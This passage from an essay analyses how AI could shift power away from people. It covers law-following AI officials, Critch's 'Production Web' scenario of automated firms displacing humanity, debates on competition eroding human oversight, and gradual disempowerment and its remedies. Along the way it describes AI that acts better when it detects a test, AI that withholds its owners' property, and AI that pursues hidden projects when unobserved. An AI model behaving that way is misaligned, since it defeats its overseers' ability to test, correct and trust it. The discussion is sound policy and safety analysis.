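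Under the proposal, an AI official would still take instructions from the elected government, but limits set by the legislature and the courts would take priority. Albania's Constitutional Court reached a similar position on responsibility when it held that AI cannot enlarge an official's powers. Its rule lets a court punish the official after an unlawful act, whereas a law-following AI would refuse to take part. Prevention matters most in a coup, since the courts may not be able to punish anyone afterwards.

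However, someone has to interpret the law, and a government's lawyers can interpret it in the government's favor. In 2002, lawyers in the US Department of Justice wrote secret opinions approving interrogation methods that many other lawyers considered torture. An AI that accepted the executive's interpretation would have complied, but one that relied on its own would give its developer a great deal of influence over the state. The AI could instead follow the courts where they have ruled and otherwise refuse to do anything irreversible until they do, though wars and emergencies would not always allow the delay.

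Laws can also be unjust. In 1933, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, and an AI that put the law first might have enforced whatever laws the cabinet made. Human officials can refuse a lawful order because it is wrong, although most German officials did not. Developers could build an AI to refuse such orders too, but voters need officials to carry out policies even when the officials dislike them. An AI that refused too readily would put its developer's morals above the result of an election. A short list of acts that the AI would refuse even if the law allowed them, such as killing peaceful protesters, might be the most that opposing parties could agree on.

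A government that controls the AI could retrain it to obey. The legislature or the courts would therefore need their own way to inspect it, and enough skill to understand what they found. *Rapid fire governance*, a collection of ideas for democratic reform, warns that AI will by default strengthen the executive far more than the legislature. It suggests giving every member of the US Congress access to AI as strong as the best the executive has.

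Inspectors could give a copy of the AI thousands of unlawful orders and count how many it obeyed, a test that is not available to anyone judging a general's loyalty. A capable system might recognise the test and behave better than it would when working for the government, so inspectors would also have to look for signs of that. As long as the AI remained in use, they would need to keep confirming that the government was running the version they had tested.

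## Competition that rewards giving up human control

A government or company that takes time to inspect an AI system may fall behind one that doesn't. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argued that this kind of pressure could cause humans to lose control of the economy even if nobody wanted that to happen. He illustrates this mainly with a story called the Production Web.

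### Automated companies that trade with one another

The story starts with a useful product and gets worse in small steps:

1. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between staff.
2. Companies that rely on it heavily pull ahead. The rest have to follow, and some replace even their chief executives.
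3. The most automated companies make deals fastest. Those in materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court.
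5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down.
6. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out.

In the story, nobody decides that the economy should stop serving people. Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its software follows a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned early on for business success.

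Critch then retells the story with different details, and people lose control in every version. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom until stricter countries give in. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency go from their first deals to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year.

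Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and it hardly matters who they are. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to change that person's.

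In the Production Web, competition keeps companies automating. If one board refuses, its customers go to a rival, so fixing or shutting down a single AI system would change little. Possible remedies include giving every system a strong preference against displacing people and reducing the competitive pressure. Critch thinks society arguably needs both. He also thinks some competitive processes of this kind are good, such as a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

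One reader objected that companies in the stories always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against a company with no people in it. This would slow the process, but it might not change the outcome.

### Would an aligned company abandon its shareholders?

Christiano could not see why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would end up in this position. Such a company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as much as it could, but it would do so to make money for its shareholders to spend on things they wanted. If drinking water ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure water as other machines worked to secure electricity. Well before that, the AI would warn the board that the companies were heading for disaster.

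Critch answered with an example of an AI chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors correct decisions that aren't quite what they wanted. These check-ins slow the company down, and rivals have started to skip theirs, so the board tells the AI to act without checking in. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law can get in the way. They are in much the same position as the two farmers whose agents both pump hard.

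Christiano replied that this AI is misaligned. He argued that alignment research is meant to avoid systems that take their owners' property and won't give it back when asked, where only daily supervision could have prevented this. He accepted that an aligned system won't automatically be good at bargaining with others.

The two cases seem different to me only in what happens between check-ins.

To keep up with rivals, a firm's directors may tell an AI to make decisions without checking with them. If it then picks a factory site they would have disliked, it is still following their orders. An AI that keeps the profits when the shareholders ask for them is disobeying. Competition explains the first kind of failure, but the Production Web scenario ends in disaster only if the second kind happens too.

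Critch also described how the change could spread between countries. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficient production. The group's companies give their culture an advantage, though never enough to alarm the leaders on either side. The other culture falls behind and lets a similar group grow. Critch feared that the two groups would then cooperate better than the cultures around them, because it is easier to agree on a simple goal like production than on everything people value.

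Christiano asked for a concrete case. If an American widget maker gave its production secrets to Chinese widget makers, it would do worse than American rivals that sold theirs. Competition would therefore eliminate the cooperation that Critch's explanation depends on. Critch replied that two companies might still charge each other less if both gained from it. But companies that serve their shareholders can make the same deals, so these deals give no special advantage to companies that serve nobody.

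### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought of alignment as a quantity that can get close to 1 without reaching it, and he warned against rounding it up to 1. Although 1 to the power of a million is 1, 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. When an operation happens a million times, as in his example, even very rare errors become almost certain.

That matters only if the errors add up. A driver makes thousands of small steering errors on a long journey but still arrives, because she keeps correcting them. An AI that wanted its owners to correct it might improve in the same way. Systems above some threshold of alignment would then move closer to what their owners wanted, while those below it would drift away. Critch considered this possibility but doubted that a system that started far from perfect alignment could reach it. Christiano agreed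 that alignment comes in degrees, but thought Critch's chief executive fell far short of being aligned.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement was about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition was to blame for the missed check-ins. If correcting it took a large part of the original training effort, it was badly misaligned from the start.

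Critch expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage. Keeping people safe in a world full of such systems might require a much higher standard of reliability, and no single company would have a reason to meet it.

### How much it costs to keep human values

Christiano's broader reply was that protecting what people care about costs so little that competition would punish it very slowly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while a less frugal owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. If everyone earns the same return, then once the economy has grown by a factor G, the less frugal owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

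G^(s/a − 1)

where s is that owner's savings rate and a is the average rate. After 10,000-fold growth, this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69. The owner has lost about a third of their original share. Christiano estimated the loss at about half, so the correct figure supports his point better than his own did. The owner is also about 6,900 times richer than at the start.

Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. For the very long run, he relied on Shulman's argument that a civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could expand almost as fast as one that only wanted to expand, if it delayed creating those lives until there was almost no space left to colonise.

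Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years of transformative AI, when small advantages might decide who gained control.

Human oversight may also cost more than a comfortable life. Waiting for human approval may reduce what a company earns on all its business, whereas an owner who spends a little more still earns the full return on the rest of their wealth. The table shows how much of its original share of the economy a company would keep after 10,000-fold growth if it kept human control and everyone else gave it up.

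| Cost of keeping people in control | Share kept |
| --- | --- |
| A single loss of 10% of its resources | 90% |
| Reinvesting 95% of income instead of 99% | 69% |
| Growing at a rate 10% lower than everyone else's | 40% |
| Growing at half the rate of everyone else | 1% |

### The two-team model

In a 2025 debate about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions, one participant described a contest between two teams, each made up of people and an AI, with the people initially in charge. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same, but insist on staying in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at that point survives. The participant predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in control.

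The conclusion follows almost directly from the rules, because B accepts a limit that A does not and the loser disappears. An opponent asked why both teams couldn't survive, with B holding a somewhat smaller share. The answer also depended on whether B's caution would put it further behind every week or set it back only once.

The opponent then worked through a version with two AI companies. A cares only that its AI systems and their successors have power, while B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and the winner takes everything.

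If B already knows how to align AI, its systems can compete exactly as A's do and let people decide later how to use the winnings, so B's chance of winning stays close to 50%. If B has to spend an extra month on alignment, and this works half the time, B wins only if it has a lead of more than a month and the work succeeds. Its chance falls to 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. This large drop comes from not having solved alignment. The opponent expected that once B had aligned its AI, keeping people in control would put it at a negligible disadvantage.

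The first participant expected the disadvantage to continue. An honest AI might tell its owners that it could build a successor to keep them ahead, but with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and they might accept. If they took ten such gambles, their chance of still having aligned AI would be about 35%. Even a perfectly aligned system has to be tested before anyone can reasonably trust it, and people who skipped the tests would move faster.

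Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while its rival spends everything on ten AI workers. Investors would back the rival. This is a good argument that people will lose jobs, but a person could still own the rival and decide what it does with its profits. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes the same distinction with the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect her children, where the guard does the work in service of the parent's values.

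Whether the two teams could bargain depends on what they want. If A's people would also prefer to stay in charge, both teams would gain from agreeing that neither will remove its people. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about races like this, because they leave everyone worse off and so give all sides a reason to stop. He is more worried about agents that value growth for its own sake, which he compares to locusts. Such agents would burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, and would have no reason to accept a truce. The only protection might be to stop anyone from creating them, but a government powerful enough to do that would be dangerous too.

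Competition may threaten human values less than this suggests. Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that competition produced those values. But people's ancestors competed under very different conditions, so automated companies might develop quite different values.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Waiting for human approval is a bigger disadvantage when rivals act quickly. An hour's delay hardly matters to a company choosing where to build a factory. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, however, a restaurant whose agent waited for the owner's approval would lose most of its sales to faster rivals.

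Computer security is moving in the same direction. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. This average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will be less than a minute by 2028. At that speed, a defender who takes an hour to approve a repair, which would have been fast enough in 2025, would be far too late. The piece calls human review both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage", and raises the concern that some reviewers already approve decisions without really checking them.

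In war, an enemy can make human control impossible. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. A jammed drone that waited for permission would be useless. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a June 2026 report that Ukraine had used ten AI-controlled drones in this way, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The following month, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that nobody had been controlling it.

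Some armed forces are also cutting review to move faster. In the AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may not have meant alignment in the technical sense. But he also listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told officials to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

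KJZZ

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story from a public radio station in Arizona, covers an audit of the Pentagon's AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, asked officials about 10 of more than 300 projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. However, most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The audit shows weak oversight, but some of the weakness may come from a lack of staff rather than pressure from rivals.

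The Pentagon has kept human review where its own systems are at stake. Rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve any change AI makes to security- or safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This fits Christiano's view that organisations have strong reasons to keep AI doing what they want. They have weaker reasons to pay for checks that protect other people. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's defence ministry for planning more autonomous targeting while failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell how many lives human review saves.

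### Whether the slower side keeps what it owns

Christiano's savings calculation assumes that the worst that can happen to a cautious owner is a falling share of the economy. This is roughly true of companies under a working legal system. A faster rival can take a company's customers but can't seize its factories, and shareholders can live well on a smaller share of a much larger economy. A government can also require every company to keep a person in charge, so that no company is at a disadvantage for doing so.

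The two-team model fits war better, because the winner can take everything the loser has. Christiano thought competition would most obviously cause harm through insecure property or a war between blocs that saved at different rates. A bloc that had lost a third of its relative strength might lose the rest in such a war. The military evidence therefore comes from the setting where the pressure to give up control is strongest, so it is a poor guide to how fast ordinary companies would give it up.

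Rivals in that setting can still try to bargain, as Shulman expected the major powers to do if their survival was at stake. In 2026, Britain moved both towards relaxing human control of weapons and towards an international agreement on them. In June, Semafor reported that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, and that one had said adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". By December, Britain, which had previously considered existing law sufficient, had joined a consensus at the United Nations to prepare a new instrument on autonomous weapons, which could become a binding protocol. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* quotes a minister as saying that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

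An agreement of this kind would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's permission may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove that restriction.

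## Whether institutions serve people they no longer need

A rule that keeps people in charge of companies or weapons works only while a government wants to enforce it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and other institutions may stop serving people once AI can do what these institutions now need people to do. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system trying to seize power. This could happen even if every system did what its operator asked, so better direct alignment would not necessarily prevent it.

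The argument has three main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Votes and ownership are too weak to take its place.

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it disappear. They claim only that institutions give people much of what they want, not that institutions are just. They also expect AI to follow institutions' bad incentives more effectively than people do.

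### Workers and consumers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying workers, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Coffee growers who have never heard of a particular worker still grow what she likes to drink because she has money to spend, and she has money because an employer needs her work. If AI does that work instead, she has less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what she wants. The change could also reinforce itself, because people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

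*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of American output fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019 by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, although Kulveit and colleagues describe the share as stable for over a century. AI can't have caused much of this decline. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites evidence that much of the rise in capital's share came from housing and companies' markups rather than from productive machines. It also describes the evidence on whether AI is displacing workers as mixed.

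Average wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If automation raises output per worker from $100 to $150 and cuts labour's share from 60% to 50%, the average wage rises from $60 to $75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would still raise average wages in the United States. It would also widen inequality, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

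Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka model what could happen later, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Output depends on hardware, such as computers and robots, and on the thinking that directs it. Once AI is good enough, it can supply all the thinking, but neither hardware nor thinking is much use without the other. One simple case of their model is

Y = 2KS / (K + S)

where Y is output, K is hardware and S is the total thinking done by people and AI. The table shows who would earn what if each kind of input earned what an extra unit of it adds to output. People supply 100 units of thinking throughout.

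| | Output | Hardware owners | AI owners | Workers | Workers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 units of hardware, no AI | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 units of hardware, 800 of AI | 180 | 162 | 16 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 900 units of hardware, 800 of AI | 900 | 450 | 400 | 50 | 5.6% |

In a model by Growiec and his coauthors, wages collapse when AI outgrows hardware, even though output nearly doubles. Wages return to their starting level once hardware catches up, but by then the economy is nine times as large. They expect hardware to remain the bottleneck, which would push hardware owners' share of income towards 100%.

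Kulveit and colleagues would call the last row relative disempowerment, in which people live as well as before but direct a much smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said people might first enjoy cheap services and luxury apartments for a long time. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce. A family with an acre of land might then seem selfish to those who could use the same sunlight to run millions of virtual minds.

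People who own hardware don't need wages, so a lot depends on who owns it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and his coauthors cite figures of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts.

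Some of the gains may never reach a country's households. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes that only 45% of the gains reach households through ownership, because companies may keep some of the money and some may go to managers, suppliers or foreign investors.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

States depend on people for money, defence and administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to give people more say. An industrial economy needs educated workers, and a large army needs soldiers who think their country is worth defending. In South Korea and Taiwan, dictatorships invested in education and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

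The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments which tax AI instead of workers will likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on jobs and public services while allowing citizens little power. Their experience suggests that a state which doesn't need its people's taxes may keep them comfortable without giving them much say in how they are governed.

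Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using records that go back to 1800, found in 2011 that it doesn't. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and still is. But Norway needs most of its people to work, and even the richest oil monarchy needs police and soldiers, so there is no example yet of how a state treats its people when it needs none of them.

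AI could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order, as some did in South Korea in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they grow. Duvenaud thinks mass unemployment would give governments another reason to stop them. He argues that if 30% or 40% of people had their days free to block roads, a state that tolerated protest as much as democracies do now would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely if those people had no work to go to.

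### Ideas that don't need people to spread

Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on. A harmful idea can spread widely, but if it ruins the people who hold it, it tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in 19th-century America and have almost none today. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit will disappear once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another.

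In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make an unrelated model, Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, but it is a small early example of something that spread partly because AI systems reproduced it easily.

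People could also lose influence over culture while still working in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose work expresses different values than the people would express alone. If these teams are more efficient, they may take over culturally important work anyway.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI produces most films and news, they will still have to appeal to the people who pay for them. He also expects people to notice when AI products exploit others, and to copy those who are doing well. This seems most plausible for harms that appear quickly. If a product made people lonelier over 20 years, its users might have few unaffected people left to copy.

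### How one failure weakens the others

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence also runs the other way. If one of these systems goes wrong, it may change the other two instead of being corrected by them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

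Solving a problem in one part of society can also create a weakness in another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays Rosa a monthly income. This solves her immediate problem, but the government no longer needs her taxes and can threaten to stop her payments. Duvenaud adds that people who depend on a fixed budget have a reason to argue that other groups deserve less of it, though he accepts that they might instead work together to increase it. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make the state more vulnerable if culture stopped serving people's interests.

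Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People will have opinions about what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may even act in advance, much as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a social singularity, and thinks it could come before the technological change that people fear.

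The possibility of a backlash is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a backlash needs leverage. A general strike would hardly affect an economy that didn't run on human work. So to change the outcome, a backlash probably has to come while employers and governments still need people.

### Formal control and real control

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted in a 2025 debate about the paper that aligning every AI with some organisation's mission would be dangerous, but he doubted that anyone would do it. He expected the people who run organisations to be too savvy to give away their own power. A company exists to benefit its shareholders, who gain nothing from ending up dead or powerless, and he thought democratic governments were similar.

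He also expected people to ask AI for advice. If an honest system predicted that a way of running a company would leave its shareholders without control, they would choose another. Shareholders, ministers and rival companies wouldn't need to cooperate, because each would be protecting their own power. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, courts and governments could deal with them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

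Kulveit replied that this overstates how much control individuals have even today. In his experience, prime ministers and chief executives pursue some personal aims and avoid flagrantly harming citizens or shareholders, but mostly follow the institution's own logic, for example by making the state more powerful or the company larger. The institution rewards them with status and money, and they come to believe sincerely in what they do. He also imagined asking an honest AI about this. It might confirm that people were losing control and that the government needed massive reform, then decline to help because government-aligned overseers were monitoring it, and offer mental health advice instead.

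Suppose a chief executive would like to keep 1,000 employees whom AI could replace. She has the authority to keep or replace them, but if she keeps them and profits fall, the board will replace her with someone who won't. This supports Kulveit's description of leaders, but it doesn't show that nobody is in control. The board wants the profits, and the shareholders could in principle tell it to pursue something else. In practice, most shareholders' wishes never reach the board, as the example of Rosa's savings showed.

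People may also not get the advice. Another participant explained that, on Kulveit's view, alignment improves gradually, and a system might seem perfectly aligned for years before its faults showed. Companies might also build AI that was superb at commercial work but poor at studying slow social change, because nobody would pay for that research. One reply was that gradual progress can still be fast, and might take only months or years to produce AI that people could trust for the long term.

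*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes testing control by whether people could, in practice, take a task back from AI if they wanted to. A hospital may have the legal right to switch off the AI system that assigns its beds, but if nobody on the staff remembers how to do the job, switching it off would harm patients, so the hospital won't do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a whole government could lose control in the same way. Officials treat human judgment as an expensive delay and hand more decisions to AI, and people get worse at making those decisions until they can no longer challenge the results, even though citizens can still vote. The hospital could avoid the problem by training staff to assign beds and having them do it one day a month, though this would be less efficient.

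### Power for a few

Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a few people ending up with nearly all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

He argues that when wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the capital, and by default that will be people. Even if AI systems could earn money, making more of them is easy, so competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control against their will. There are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them and help them reach agreements.

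Duvenaud offers two historical cases on the other side. The English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. So owning nearly everything at the start of a great change doesn't guarantee power at the end. But the aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, so the cases fit Davidson's prediction as well as Duvenaud's. An owner with a good AI adviser might also do better than an aristocrat who kept his money in land, because the adviser would move the owner's money into the new industries.

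Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people will keep a small income from the machine economy forever. He estimates a 70% to 80% chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100, but that includes AI systems seizing power, which he expects to cut the gradual process short.

Supporting everyone might not cost the owners much. One participant in the 2025 debate estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost about 1% of the world's GDP. Another replied that maintaining today's standard of living takes nearly all of GDP. If the economy grew a hundredfold, that standard of living would cost about 1% of the larger GDP. Whether most people received that 1% would then depend on the few who controlled the rest.

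Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposite view. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for sale. The AI pursues worthless projects of its own when it can get away with it, but it isn't trying to seize power. People who use it anyway get ahead of those who don't, and adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that an AI has every right to make paperclips. They come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. A sensible minority holds out, but its share of the economy keeps shrinking. This scenario avoids Greenblatt's objection about advice, because people can get the truth but don't want it. However, it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years, which Davidson doubts because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during that time.

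Because the process is slow, Davidson suggests postponing most work on it until people can see what is going wrong. Waiting makes sense for the leaders he has in mind, who would keep their power in the meantime, but it is riskier for everyone else, whose ability to demand changes may be among the first things they lose.

### Personal AI against companies and states

Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include giving every person a loyal AI, which might seem to restore some of that ability. In a June 2025 essay, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that this isn't enough. One reason is that companies and states can afford better AI than most people, who may not even notice the difference, as in *Project Deal*.

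The other reason is that institutions have more to gain from AI. Kulveit asks the reader to imagine that individuals now have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and companies and states have 20% each. Companies currently rely on human brains, which are poorly suited to running them. A firm with 50,000 employees loses information between departments, waits for meetings and makes decisions that many of its staff misunderstand. Copies of one AI with a shared memory would have few of these problems. A person's brain, by contrast, is already good at running that person's life. So even if everyone got equally good AI, institutions would probably improve more than individuals, and individuals' share would fall.

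A company's AI systems would also share a goal, while each customer's AI would have its own. One commenter replied that personal AIs with similar values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. The results of *Worse Together* cast doubt on this, but much of the trouble it reports came from mistakes that better systems may not make.

The same commenter suggested that new technology could let people leave a society that no longer served them and live in space colonies. If companies' AI cared about human welfare, people might also do well without any power, as pets often do. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since how well a pet lives depends on an owner it didn't choose.

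Another commenter thought inequality would grow even if only individuals had AI and every AI was equally intelligent. Large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones because some investments are open only to people with a lot of money. Most people's AI couldn't make those investments for them.

### One dominant AI, a few, or one for everybody

Kosoy's three cases help show when personal AI could work. They depend on how quickly an AI system's power grows with the money spent on it. Suppose power equals spending raised to the exponent *r*, and one company spends as much on AI as a million people put together. If the company builds one large system and each person has a small one, the company's system has 1,000,000^(*r* − 1) times the combined power of the small ones.

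| *r* | Company's power compared with the people's |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Equal |
| 1.1 | 4 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times |

When *r* is below 1, small systems give more power per dollar. But the company can also buy a million small systems, so it still does no worse than the people.

If *r* is high, whoever spends the most may end up with the only AI system that matters. Moderate values correspond to a handful of powerful systems, a case in which Kosoy expected a free market to make most people irrelevant. If *r* is low, everyone could have an AI worth having.

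Even then, the million people match the company only if they can spend as much as it does and pool what they get. People without wages would need some other income to spend that much, so Kosoy's most hopeful case also depends on who owns the capital.

The evidence on returns to scale is unsettled. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites Korinek and Vipra's work on how economies of scale and scope can push AI markets towards concentration, while *How to Count AIs* cites Goldstein and Salib's article *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. Both could be right if the market ends up with four or five suppliers. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026) predicts that no person, organisation or AI will dominate all the others for at least a few more years. For now, the world looks closest to the case with a few powerful systems.

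### Slowing the loss of need

Some remedies aim to keep institutions dependent on people. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, stop AI from owning assets, or tax AI and use the money to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that gives up much of AI's benefit may fall behind one that doesn't.

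### Broad ownership of capital

Spreading ownership would strengthen one of the two kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues consider too weak. In the last row of the table on hardware and AI, suppose there are 100 workers, who earn 0.5 each. If each also owned a hundredth of the hardware, each worker's income would rise to 5. Growiec and his coauthors conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would probably have to come from sharing out the returns to capital. A government could do this by giving everyone capital (universal basic capital), or by taxing capital and paying everyone an income that rises with the returns.

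The two policies could pay Rosa the same amount but leave her with different amounts of power. A payment depends on each year's politics. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Taking away people's shares is usually harder. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group soon controlled much of the country's industry. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares to raise money in an emergency.

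Ownership would protect people only as well as the state protected property. It would also do little for countries that own few AI companies or data centres. Growiec and his coauthors observe that inequality within such a country would be the same whether the gains went to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves. Its citizens would need shares in foreign capital, but the governments that could arrange this aren't accountable to them.

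*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to serve citizens. The same reasoning applies to distributing shares in AI companies, because the owners will have more to lose from redistribution as the companies grow, and more money to spend on preventing it.

### Public AI

A government could also provide AI directly, by owning computers and models and giving everyone equal access to them. This would narrow the gap between the AI representing individuals and the AI representing companies. Public provision could matter a great deal if returns to scale are high, because a public body could build a large system that no individual could afford.

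The proposed assembly of equally powerful, government-run AI representatives is one version of this. It would make people more dependent on the state, and Kulveit and colleagues expect many remedies to go wrong in this way. Distributing computing power to citizens might reduce the danger. If every citizen owned a permit for an equal share of the country's computing power, companies would have to rent permits from citizens to use it. Companies would then still need people, even if they no longer needed their work. But they would need the permits only because the law required them, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby to change it.

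### Redesigning institutions along with AI

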